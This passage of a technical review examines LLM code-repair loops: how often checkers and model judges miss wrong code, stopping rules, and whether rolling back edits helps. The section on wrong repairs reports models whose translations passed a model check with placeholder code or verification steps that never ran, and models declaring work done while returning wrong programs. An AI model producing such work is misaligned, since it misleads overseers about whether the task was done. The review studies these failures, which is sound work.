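A loop with rollback may need a slightly higher cap, because a rejected edit uses up a round without changing the code. TraceCoder's rule, which stops the loop after a set number of attempts without a new best score, allows for this better than a fixed total. If a loop stops after three or four rounds, the interval between semantic checks matters much less. With the figures in the first example, the best interval is longer than the whole run, so the loop should run its semantic check once, on the code it is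 about to return.

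## When the checks miss errors

A repair loop that runs its semantic check only once, at the end, returns whatever code the check accepts. How often it returns wrong code therefore depends on how often the check misses errors, which is hard to tell from a single accuracy figure.

### What 85% accuracy can mean

Jiang and colleagues publish the four numbers behind the 85% accuracy of TestGenAgent, AkiraRust's test-writing agent. The table below adds totals.

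| | Agent flags the code | Agent accepts the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is wrong | 0.78 | 0.10 (misses) | 0.88 |
| Code is correct | 0.05 (false alarms) | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The four numbers add up to 1 and neither row does, so they must be shares of all cases. The paper's "10% false negative" and "5% false positive" are also shares of all cases, and dividing them by the row totals gives the error rates. TestGenAgent accepts 0.10/0.88 = 11% of wrong code and flags 0.05/0.12 = 42% of correct code. Of the programs it accepts, 0.10/0.17 = 59% are wrong. Because 88% of the cases were wrong, a checker that flagged everything would be 88% accurate, which is better than TestGenAgent.

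The probability that accepted code is correct depends heavily on the share of checked code that is wrong. The next table varies only that share and keeps the two error rates fixed.

| Share of code that is wrong | Accepted code that is wrong | Flagged code that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 59% | 6% |
| 50% | 16% | 32% |
| 20% | 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 2% | 81% |

When most of the code is correct, a check's acceptance is fairly trustworthy, but most of its flags are false alarms. A loop that rolled back on every flag would mostly discard good work.

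These rates are uncertain because Jiang and colleagues give no sample size. If they used 100 cases, only 12 would have been correct, and 5 false alarms out of 12 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 15% to 72%.

The table also conflicts with AkiraRust's main result. TestGenAgent passed about 92% of the finished repairs, but with a false-alarm rate of 42%, it would pass only 58% even if every repair were correct. Either the table comes from a very different set of cases or its rates are far off, so readers can't use it to correct the 92% figure.

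### How misses change the equilibrium

Suppose the loop uses its check as a gate and keeps the previous code whenever the check rejects a revision. Let *m* be the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A revision that breaks correct code now does lasting damage only if the check misses it, so the damage rate falls from β to β*m*. A successful repair survives only if the check doesn't reject it, so the repair rate falls from α to α(1 − *f*). The equilibrium share of correct code becomes

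$$q^* = \frac{\alpha(1-f)}{\alpha(1-f)+\beta m}.$$

The table is an illustration that combines results from two separate studies, and nobody has run this combination. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured the repair and damage rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite making small edits to C++ programs. The gate's error rates are TestGenAgent's on Rust.

| | Repair rate | Damage rate | Equilibrium | Correct after 10 revisions, if all start correct |
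|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% | 18% |
| Gate | 0.036 | 0.033 | 52% | 75% |

The gate multiplies the equilibrium odds of correct code by (1 − *f*)/*m*, which is 5.1 here. If a check accepts code at random, 1 − *f* equals *m*, so the equilibrium stays the same and the loop approaches it more slowly.

Reducing misses helps more than reducing false alarms in this example. Halving the miss rate would raise the equilibrium from 52% to 68%, while removing every false alarm would raise it to 65%. Raising the equilibrium to 90% without changing the false-alarm rate would require cutting the miss rate from 11% to about 1.4%.

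A gate also can't fully make up for a poor editor. Using the same model, edit format and starting code at temperature 0.7, Wang-Lin and colleagues measured a repair rate of 0.020 and a damage rate of 0.216. Those rates imply an equilibrium of 8%, which the same gate would raise only to 32%.

The formula uses the same miss rate, *m*, for every wrong edit. But a check that accepts the half-length loop once will probably accept it every time. For that kind of edit, *m* is close to 1 and the gate offers almost no protection.

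### Models as judges

A model that judges code is easy to add to a repair loop, so its error rates matter. Gao and colleagues had three models judge the 2,700 revisions from their forced-revision experiment. They measured coverage, the share of revisions a judge accepts, and risk, the share of accepted revisions that are wrong.

The three judges were Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had written the revisions and judged them in a fresh context. With the default cut-off, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 75.7% of the revisions, and 9.5% of those were wrong. When Gao and colleagues set each judge's cut-off to accept 70% of the revisions, the share of accepted revisions that were wrong was 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and 24.0% for DeepSeek-Coder. The judge from a different model family therefore did much worse than the model that wrote the code. The share was also lower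 for Qwen2.5-14B than for DeepSeek-Coder at every acceptance rate from 60% to 90%.

Counting each distinct program only once raised the risk for all three judges, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it rose from 5.0% to 40.0%.

*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on C programs. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B each wrote solutions to the same 89 short tasks. Of the resulting 356 programs, 201 passed all their tests. Each model then judged every program from the task description and the code alone. The ranges in the table cover the four sets of programs.

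| Judge | Correct programs it accepted | Accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98–100% | 45–65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2–17% | 50–88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80–92% | 60–68% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83–88% | 52–65% |

Gemma accepted almost every program and Llama 3 8B rejected almost every one, so neither was much use as a judge. Llama 3 70B did better, but the published percentages imply that it accepted about 95 of the 155 wrong programs, a miss rate of around 61%. Current models are far stronger, so these rates are out of date, but builders should still test whether a judge gives nearly every program the same verdict.

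In a second task, Dolcetti and colleagues asked the models about specific security vulnerabilities. Llama 3 8B found only 1 of the 25 that a static analyser had reported. The misses barely lowered its accuracy, which was 97% to 99%, because the right answer to nearly every question was "no".

### Stopping on a judgement or on tests

Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs to see how a judge's errors affect what a loop returns. Each rule accepted the first of a run's three revisions that satisfied it and rejected the run if none did. The model could see the results of the "visible tests" while editing, but it couldn't see the "further tests", which are a separate set.

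| Stopping rule | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that were wrong | Runs accepted and correct | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model declares that it is done | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
| Model declares, and visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
| Model declares, and further tests pass | 77.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B accepts | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% | 1.52 |
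| Further tests pass | 78.8% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B accepts, further tests pass, evidence is current | 38.4% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 2.27 |

When the model controlled when to stop, it stopped almost immediately and returned 265 wrong programs. Requiring the visible tests to pass before stopping prevented 248 of those. It also raised the share of runs that ended with accepted, correct code, because runs that would have stopped with a wrong program got another revision. The requirement added about half a revision per run.

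The strictest rule returned no wrong programs either, but it accepted fewer than half as many runs as the other rules. Much of that difference probably comes from the experiment's design, in which many runs had stale evidence or none.

The zeros in the table don't mean that the further tests catch everything. The runs covered only 30 tasks, and repeated runs on one task tend to succeed or fail together, so Gao and colleagues count 30 independent observations rather than hundreds. If the true risk were 9.5% per task, 30 tasks in a row would still show no errors 5% of the time, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. The data therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a risk of up to

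$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 9.5\%.$$

Treating all 1,877 revisions that passed the further tests as independent would give a bound of 0.16%, which is far too optimistic for new tasks.

The hidden tests used to judge whether a program was correct came from the same benchmark as the further tests. If both sets omit the same kind of input, a program that fails on such input would pass the gate and still count as correct.

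### When two judges share a mistake

Requiring two judges to agree seems like an easy way to reduce misses. If each accepts 10% of wrong programs and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. Gao and colleagues give the general formula. If judge *i* accepts a share *f*ᵢ of wrong programs, then

$$P(\text{both accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = f_1 f_2 + D_{12},$$

where *D*₁₂ measures how much more often the two judges accept the same wrong program than they would by chance.

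For the two Qwen judges at 70% coverage, *D*₁₂ was 0.060, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.001 to 0.133). About 30% of the revisions were wrong, so the risks above imply that the smaller judge accepted about 12% of wrong programs and the larger about 10%. Both judges would accept about 1% of wrong programs if their errors were independent, but with the measured overlap they both accept about 7%. This is only a modest improvement on the larger judge alone.

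The errors of Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek were almost uncorrelated at the same coverage. But DeepSeek accepted more than half of the wrong programs, so the pair would still accept around 6% of them. At 75% coverage, errors overlapped more than expected by chance in all three pairs, so the overlap between two judges depends on coverage as well as on the models.

Judges can make the same mistakes because they read the same description and learned from similar material. If the comment above `neighbour_products` says only that it "adds up the products of pairs", two models may read this as separate pairs and accept the half-length loop. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that models with different names may still share training sources or interpretations, and suggests looking at where judges actually disagree. A second check adds more if it uses a different kind of evidence, such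 as running the code.

### Wrong repairs that pass tests

Wrong repairs can also pass tests, including tests that the model never sees. Gao and colleagues tried their contract on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, using four combinations of model and software. With the contract on, the loop accepted a repair only if it passed a private set of tests. The loops accepted 19 repairs in 576 attempts, and 6 of those 19 were wrong despite passing the private tests. All six came from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two bugs. Nineteen accepted repairs are too few to give a reliable error rate.

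In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one Django task, the code had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string first. The original test used only a password that was already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues inspected 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had wrong logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

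Tests written to catch plausible wrong patches strengthened the check more than tests written to raise coverage. The first set of generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that no test had reached raised this only to 198. A model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and adding tests to catch those raised the number to 251. Coverage helped so little because a single small test can run every line of the code, as a test on [1, 2] does with the half-length loop.

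Repeated revision can make a weak check look better than it is. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment on 449 Python tasks in which models revised their patches against generated tests, and the patches that passed were then checked against withheld tests.

| Model | Passed generated tests at first | Of those, failed withheld tests | Passed generated tests after revision | Of those, failed withheld tests |
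|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

With each model, revision increased the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 22. Wrong patches accounted for 14 of that increase for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, and correct patches for the other 8 and 9. Revising against the tests therefore helped, but much less than the pass count suggested.

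A check inside the loop can also fail in simpler ways. *More with Less* (2026), a study of systems that translate scientific code, used a second model-based check on 999 translated programs. This check flagged 117 of them (11.7%) as wrongly passed by the original check. The most common problems were placeholder code instead of a real implementation (31 programs), numerical errors (28) and verification steps that never ran (25). Because the second check also used a model, it may have missed some errors or flagged some that weren't there.

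Human reviewers apply a broader standard than tests do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR adjusted that figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Some rejections were for broken functionality, but others were for style and code quality, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often the tests miss wrong behaviour. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

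### Checks that reject correct code

A stricter check can miss fewer errors and still make the repair loop perform worse. Yu and colleagues found that their stronger tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, because they required details of the reference patch that the issue didn't ask for. They corrected those tests before producing the results above.

Even the newest models write checks that accept some invalid solutions and reject many valid ones. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by having them write executable checkers for 222 tasks, including 47 code repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and running each checker on hidden valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions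 and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. On the code tasks, the checkers accepted an average of only 40.2% of valid patches.

In the records Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every example for their task. A loop using such a checker would reject every repair of that bug until it ran out of attempts, though its checks might work well on other bugs. The average false-rejection rate doesn't show this, so a builder should also count the bugs whose checker never accepts anything.

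The models tested their own checkers but often missed these faults. For one Django bug, the only correct patch the model used to test its checker edited `query.py`, and the checker accepted it. The checker wrongly rejected valid fixes in `__init__.py`, but the model never tested one. More tests with patches to `query.py` wouldn't have exposed the problem. In other cases, the model submitted a checker that had never accepted a complete correct solution.

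Benchmark tests often accept wrong fixes and reject correct ones. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some had tests that required details missing from the task description, while others had tests that let incomplete fixes pass. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, found that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Both rates depend on a model's judgement of which solutions were correct.

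### Auditing a checker

Before relying on a checker, a builder can measure its errors by testing it on edits already known to be good or bad. The following procedure draws on the methods and mistakes in these studies.

1. **Collect edits for bugs with known fixes.** For each bug, include the developers' fix, a correct alternative that works differently, the unfixed program, and several wrong edits that compile and pass the existing tests. Wrong edits from the loop's own runs are especially useful.
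2. **Label the edits independently of the checker.** Use strong tests and human review, and keep an "uncertain" label. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit in which reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.
3. **Test the audit itself.** Run every edit more than once to find unstable results. Then try three dummy checkers, which accept everything, reject everything, or accept only the developers' fix. If one of them gets a perfect score, the collection is too narrow. Yin and colleagues use these dummy checkers in their own audit, and had to drop 35 tasks from one benchmark because its software counted skipped tests as passes.
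4. **Run the checker as the loop would.** Don't give it the developers' fix or anything else that would be missing for a new bug. Private or recent bugs are safer, because OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.
5. **Report misses and false alarms separately.** Count crashes and timeouts on their own. Then use the share of wrong code in the loop's real runs to calculate how often an accepted state would be wrong.
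6. **Fix the checker and audit it again on new bugs.** The edits that revealed a fault can no longer give a fair measure of the improved checker.

Loosening a strict test in the last step can make it miss errors it used to catch. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of overly strict benchmark tests, accepts a looser version only if at least one test still fails on the unfixed program, the reference fix passes every test, and patches that passed before still pass.

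A small audit for `neighbour_products` could use two correct edits and three wrong ones. The correct edits are the `saturating_sub` loop and a version built on `windows(2)`. The wrong ones are the half-length loop, the `v.len() - 1` loop that fails on an empty slice, and a function that always returns 0.

| Check | Wrong edits accepted, out of 3 | Correct edits rejected, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miri, run on [1, 2] | 3 | 0 |
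| Test on [1, 2] | 2 | 0 |
| Tests on [ ], [1, 2], [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 4] | 0 | 0 |
| The same four tests, and the code must use `saturating_sub` | 0 | 1 |

An audit that used only the first correct edit would have given the last two checks the same perfect score.

Testing a check on five edits to one function can show that it is bad, but not that its error rate is low. The number of bugs an audit needs follows from the bound used earlier: if a checker catches every wrong edit from *n* independent bugs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 9.5% for 30 bugs, 3% for 100 and 1% for about 300. Ten wrong edits for the same bug count as roughly one observation if they all contain the same mistake.

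The audit also needs many correct edits. PATCH-SIM, the filter that reduced the number of correct first-choice patches in an earlier example, kept all 29 correct machine-written patches in its original evaluation. In a separate test in the same paper, it rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches, including valid fixes that changed the program's control flow.

A checker's error rate also depends on which tool produced the edits. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a later test of nine checkers on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool. Checkers based on similarity or trained classifiers did worse there than in earlier tests. A builder who switches to a new repair model should therefore repeat the audit with wrong edits from that model.

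## Whether rollback improves the final repair

Even with a reliable checker, a repair loop may gain little from rolling back. The edits it discards might have led to a correct repair, and the next attempt may be no better. To measure the effect of rollback, researchers have to run the same system with and without it, but most published figures compare systems that also differ in other ways.

### AkiraRust and RustBrain

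RustBrain's best results came from GPT-4 with a searchable store of earlier repairs, with 94.3% passing Miri and 80.4% also semantically acceptable. Without the store, the figures were 90.5% and 70.2%. The store therefore accounts for about ten percentage points of semantic acceptability, but Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison for rollback.

AkiraRust's main results are higher. Jiang and colleagues tested it on the Miri project's collection of faulty programs, which covers 47 common kinds of undefined behaviour. All of its repairs passed Miri, and about 92% were semantically correct. GPT-5 alone passed Miri only 75% of the time, and models working alone typically produced semantically correct repairs 25% to 50% of the time.

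The 92% comes from TestGenAgent, the same checker that AkiraRust uses inside the loop, so it isn't an independent measure. Part of the rise from RustBrain's 80.4% may reflect the different tests used for RustBrain. The AkiraRust paper also reports gains of 15% over an earlier tool, RustAssistant, and 50% over RustBrain. Those two figures are probably swapped, since 92% is about 14% more than RustBrain's 80.4%.

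AkiraRust also chooses its repair agents differently, and that choice matters a lot. In a preliminary test on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues scored how effective each RustBrain agent was. On one bug, the agent that adds assertions scored 0.75 and the one that modifies code scored 0.42. On another, both scored 0.60, while the agent that substitutes safe operations scored 0.20. Better agent selection alone could therefore explain much of AkiraRust's advantage.

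Jiang and colleagues compare rollback strategies on one bug, which they selected as a representative complex case. AkiraRust repaired it with 7 agent calls. With rollback switched off, AkiraRust kept building on wrong code until it reached its iteration limit and failed. RustBrain repaired the bug in four rounds with 23 agent calls.

Only the first two of these results isolate the effect of rollback. Both come from a single bug, and a repeat could give a different result because a model's output varies between runs. The comparison with RustBrain also reflects every other difference between the two systems. The selected case overstates AkiraRust's usual advantage, since RustBrain needed over three times as many agent calls as AkiraRust there but only about twice as many on complex errors in general.

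An earlier pilot compared low temperature without rollback, high temperature without rollback, and high temperature with rollback. The third set-up is missing from the paper's list but can be identified from its discussion of the results. At high temperature, adding rollback lowered the hallucination score, improved semantic accuracy and reduced the number of agent calls. The description of the pilot doesn't include the number of programs it covered.

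The lower hallucination score is weak evidence that rollback improves the final repair, because the score depends on the worst state in a run. A rule that interrupts a run when its score jumps will limit the peak score whether or not the final repair improves. The pilot also had no low-temperature runs with rollback. Its rollback returned to the initial code, so the result may not apply to other rollback targets.

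RustBrain's temperature test suggests that rollback does not make high temperatures safe to use, although the pilot might suggest that it does. RustBrain already returned to the state with the fewest errors, yet it did best at a temperature of 0.5, and fewer of its repairs had an acceptable meaning at higher temperatures.

### A trial designed in advance

Gao and colleagues' comparison of an ordinary and a guarded loop, mentioned earlier, was better controlled. They started both loops from the saved wrong and correct programs for 27 short Python tasks and used five random seeds, for a total of 540 runs. Both loops used Qwen2.5-7B with the same prompt, the same visible test results and up to three steps.

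The ordinary loop kept every patch it could read. The guarded loop kept a patch only if it passed further tests, and otherwise kept the last state that had passed. It also rejected evidence from a different code state. Gao and colleagues judged the results with tests hidden from both loops.

| Outcome | Ordinary loop | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
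| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs finished with wrong code | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
| Runs finished with correct code | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The evidence in the first row is weaker than it looks, because all 13 broken programs came from just three tasks. The difference is 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 20.7 and a p-value of 0.25. The test could not have given a lower p-value with only three affected tasks, since three coin tosses all come up the same way a quarter of the time.

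Before the trial, Gao and colleagues required the guard both to reduce the number of runs that finished with wrong code and to keep the loss of correct finished runs below 5 points. The guard met neither requirement. Only one run in 270 finished with wrong code, so there was almost nothing to reduce. Correct finishes fell by 3.0 points, but the confidence interval extended to a loss of 8.5, so the trial couldn't rule out a loss of more than 5.

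The second row is more relevant because a repair loop normally starts from faulty code. The guarded loop did slightly worse there, probably because its gate rejected some useful partial fixes. The first row covers a loop that continues after the code is already correct. If these rates held, the guard would leave more programs correct overall only if more than 35% were correct at the start, since its gains and losses balance at 35% (13 × 0.35 = 7 × 0.65).

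The trial also bundled several safeguards, so it can't show how much of either effect came from returning to a checkpoint.

### Trials on real repositories

In their trials on 24 real bugs, Gao and colleagues compared runs with and without their contract for evidence and edits. Each of the four models had 144 runs with the contract and 144 without, and each run allowed at most 15 actions, three revisions and six test runs.

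| Model | Finished, contract off | Of those, wrong | Finished, contract on | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Only 27 of the 1,152 runs finished. With three of the models, at least 95% of runs used up their 15 actions before finishing. The contract removed all four of the first model's wrong finishes, but also its only correct one. With the contract, the second model had six wrong finishes, up from none. A handful of runs on one or two bugs could reverse any of these results.

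Across all four models, correct finishes rose from 4 to 13 with the contract on. But the contract also let the loop finish from a checkpoint that had passed the checks, whereas without it the agent had to submit its patch explicitly. An agent that fixed the bug but ran out of actions before submitting could therefore count as finished only with the contract on.

Gao and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of rollback in a further 576 runs with Devstral. They switched three parts of the contract on and off independently: the check that evidence matches the code, the gate with its rollback, and the final certification. Together, the gate and rollback made no difference to wrong finishes and raised correct finishes by 0.7 percentage points, or about two runs in 288, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.4.

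That near-zero effect probably reflects the agents more than rollback, since they produced so few usable patches that there was rarely anything worth restoring. Final certification had a larger apparent effect of 6.3 points, but the difference came from four tasks and wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Switching certification off also removed the option of finishing from a checkpoint. Varying the revision limit from one to eight in another 576 runs showed no effect, because few runs reached the limit.

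### Restoring overwritten patches

Kim and colleagues restored five correct patches that agents had overwritten, and all five passed the benchmark's tests. In one of those runs, Qwen3-32B was fixing a Django bug in which a length check ran even when no maximum length was set. At turn 34, it added the missing condition, exactly as in the reference patch. Fourteen steps later, it made the same fix again, but replaced a larger block of text and deleted an unrelated assignment. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the error.

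The replay proves that recovery is possible, but Kim and colleagues found the patches by comparing them with the known fix, which made success almost certain. A repair loop in real use has no known fix, so it would have to use tests to choose which state to restore, and some of the patches that pass will be wrong.

The replay also covered only failed runs, but a rule that freezes the first passing patch would act in successful runs too. Some of those runs reach a plausible but wrong patch first and correct it later, and freezing would prevent that correction. Measuring the average benefit would therefore require counting the correct repairs that freezing prevents as well as those it preserves. Kim and colleagues leave re-running the agents with checkpoints to future work.

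The possible gain looks small. Seven models each attempted 500 tasks, and restoring the five patches from these 3,500 runs would raise the overall success rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the 25 near matches would bring the gain to 0.9 points if all of them were correct. The true gain could be larger, because comparing patches with the reference misses correct fixes that are written differently.

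The 3-point rise in GPT-5's success rate that Kim and colleagues mention in their abstract came from telling the agent when it was viewing a file that several other models had also opened, not from rollback. The rise wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08).

### Returning to the last passing patch

A fairer test applies one rule to every run, successful or not. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Done, But Still Working* with about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They recovered the patch as it stood after each command and scored the versions with hidden tests.

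One of their rules, "last pass", is a simple form of rollback. The agent works until it is done. If it changed its patch after its own tests last passed, the rule submits the version that passed. Because the agent's actions are identical with and without the rule, any difference in the result comes from the rollback.

| Runs | Change in success rate, original scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
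| Qwen3.6-27B, 386 new runs | +1.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, seven further repositories | +3.2 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 229 runs | +3.9 points | +2.6 points |

The original scoring missed changes that the agent had staged in Git, meaning marked for the next commit. Some complete final patches therefore looked empty and counted as failures, and going back to an earlier patch seemed to turn those failures into successes. After correcting this error, Yang and colleagues withdrew their claim that the rule helps Qwen3.6-27B.

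The 2.6-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash remained after the correction, but it amounts to only about six runs. It fell to 0.9 points when Yang and colleagues scored the agent's submitted patch file, where there was one. With Qwen3.8-27B, the rule never applied on the tasks they tested because the model didn't change its patch after its tests passed.

### When going back helps

Yang and colleagues also tested rules that stop a run early. Stopping at a patch has the same effect on correctness as finishing the run and then rolling back to that patch, because both return the same code. Stopping early also saves the compute that the remaining steps would use.

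They split that effect into three factors. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the rule fires, *u* the share of those in which the agent would later have changed the patch, and δ the net repair per changed patch. To get δ, they take the share of changed patches that went from wrong to correct and subtract the share that went from correct to wrong. The change in the success rate is then

$$\Delta Q = -\,r \cdot u \cdot \delta.$$

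The last factor corresponds to the expected change in the two-rate model, (1 − *q*)α − *q*β, with all later edits treated as one revision. Rolling back helps when δ is negative, which means later edits break more patches than they fix. It has no effect when the patch never changes afterwards.

The table applies this to a rule that stops once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. The first column is *r* × *u*, calculated from the published figures.

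| Model and agent framework | Runs where the rule fired and the patch later changed | Net repair per change (δ) | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | about 4% | 0.07 | −0.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent | about 35% | 0.08 | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent | about 5% | −0.18 | +0.9 points |

The first two rows use the same model, and its later changes were about equally useful in both frameworks. But in SWE-agent, the model ran for nearly twice as many steps and changed its patch much more often after its tests had passed, so returning to the earlier patch discarded more good repairs. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes did more harm than good, so the same rule helped. The repository's tests rarely passed for three other model families, Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, so the rule almost never applied.

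How readily a rule rolls back also matters. In the 386 SWE-agent runs, 24 patches that were wrong when the agent's tests first passed were correct by the end, while 3 went from correct to wrong. Always returning to the first passing patch would have saved 3 repairs and lost 24, lowering the share of correct repairs by 5.4 percentage points. On the same runs, the last-pass rule raised that share by 0.3 points because it rolled back only when the agent had no passing test for its later edits.

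Even then, passing tests were an imperfect guide, since about 30% of the patches on which these rules fired failed the hidden tests. The agent's own judgement was no better. In 439 cases, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at the first passing test whether it would submit its patch. It answered yes in only 6% to 7% of cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it chose not to submit already passed the hidden tests.

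A builder can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary recorded runs without hidden tests. If the patch rarely changes after a pass, rolling back can't help or hurt much. Estimating δ requires trusted tests, but comparing both outcomes on the same runs reduces the number of tasks needed. Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes 56 tasks this way, compared with 1,184 if the two versions run separately, which is more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Comparing outcomes on the same runs works only for rules that stop a run or select an earlier patch, because a loop that rolls back and continues will take different actions afterwards.

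### Rolling back and trying again

Choosing an earlier patch at the end of a run can only recover a repair the agent has already found. Rolling back during the run might also help the model abandon an approach that isn't working, and its reported gains are larger.

*RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) repairs security policies written in the language Rego. If the type and number of errors stay the same for five rounds, the system rolls back to the code from before the stall. An agent then reviews the earlier diagnoses and writes a new one so that the next attempt takes a different approach.

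On 1,159 real defects, the full RegoMender system passed the tests in 77.9% of cases, compared with 66.4% without rollback. The strongest competing system reached 64.5%, so removing rollback cut RegoMender's lead from 13.4 percentage points to 1.9. But rollback comes with a fresh diagnosis, which may account for much of the gain. A fair test would keep the new diagnosis without reverting the code. Removing the tool that gathers context about the code lowered the pass rate even more, so the parts of the system depend on one another.

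The same tests guided the loop and measured its success, so Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4, which played no part in the repairs, to compare the passing repairs with the developers' fixes. It classified 76.0% of all defects as having a repair that kept the intended behaviour, and its classifications matched those of expert reviewers on 96.7% of a sample of 300. This measure is more independent than AkiraRust's, but it covers the full system, not the version without rollback used for comparison.

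This trigger wouldn't catch a plausible but wrong edit. The half-length loop removes an error report, which RegoMender would count as progress. Its results support using rollback when a repair gets stuck, but provide little evidence about undoing edits that silently change what a program does.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) aims to prevent damage to earlier behaviour as a model repeatedly rewrites the program that controls a search agent. Without a validation gate and rollback, success on the validation tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16% within ten steps. The full method kept its best version. Rolling back on a validation score almost guarantees that the score won't fall, so the separate final evaluation is better evidence. Success was lower there too without the two safeguards. The experiment removed the gate and the rollback together, as Gao and colleagues' repository trials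 did.

How much work a rollback discards can matter as much as whether the system can roll back at all. *HerAgent* (2026) presents an agent that installs software projects and gets them ready to run. The agent divides the setup script into blocks and saves a checkpoint for each. With these checkpoints, it succeeded on 90.7% of projects, compared with 53.7% for a version that rolled back single commands. In one case, the failure appeared in the fifth block but came from the third. The command-level version tended to patch the symptom and leave the cause in place. A version that treated the script as one unit could reach the cause only by rewriting much of the script, at the risk of losing steps that already worked. Project setup differs from code repair, but a repair loop faces the same problem when an error surfaces several edits after its cause.

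Little of this evidence comes from the strongest current models. Yang and colleagues didn't test frontier models offered through an API. Zhang and colleagues ran their main evaluation on DeepSeek-V3.1, but repeated the comparison of whole systems with other models. RegoMender led a competing system, RepairAgent, by 43.6 points with Qwen2.5-32B but by only 9.6 with GPT-5.4, so the software around the model seems to matter less as the model improves.

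Rollback may also help stronger models less. In Cim and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Luna ended with a wrong patch in 4% of the runs in which it had earlier produced a correct one. Even a perfect rule for choosing among its earlier patches could have corrected the outcome of only those runs.
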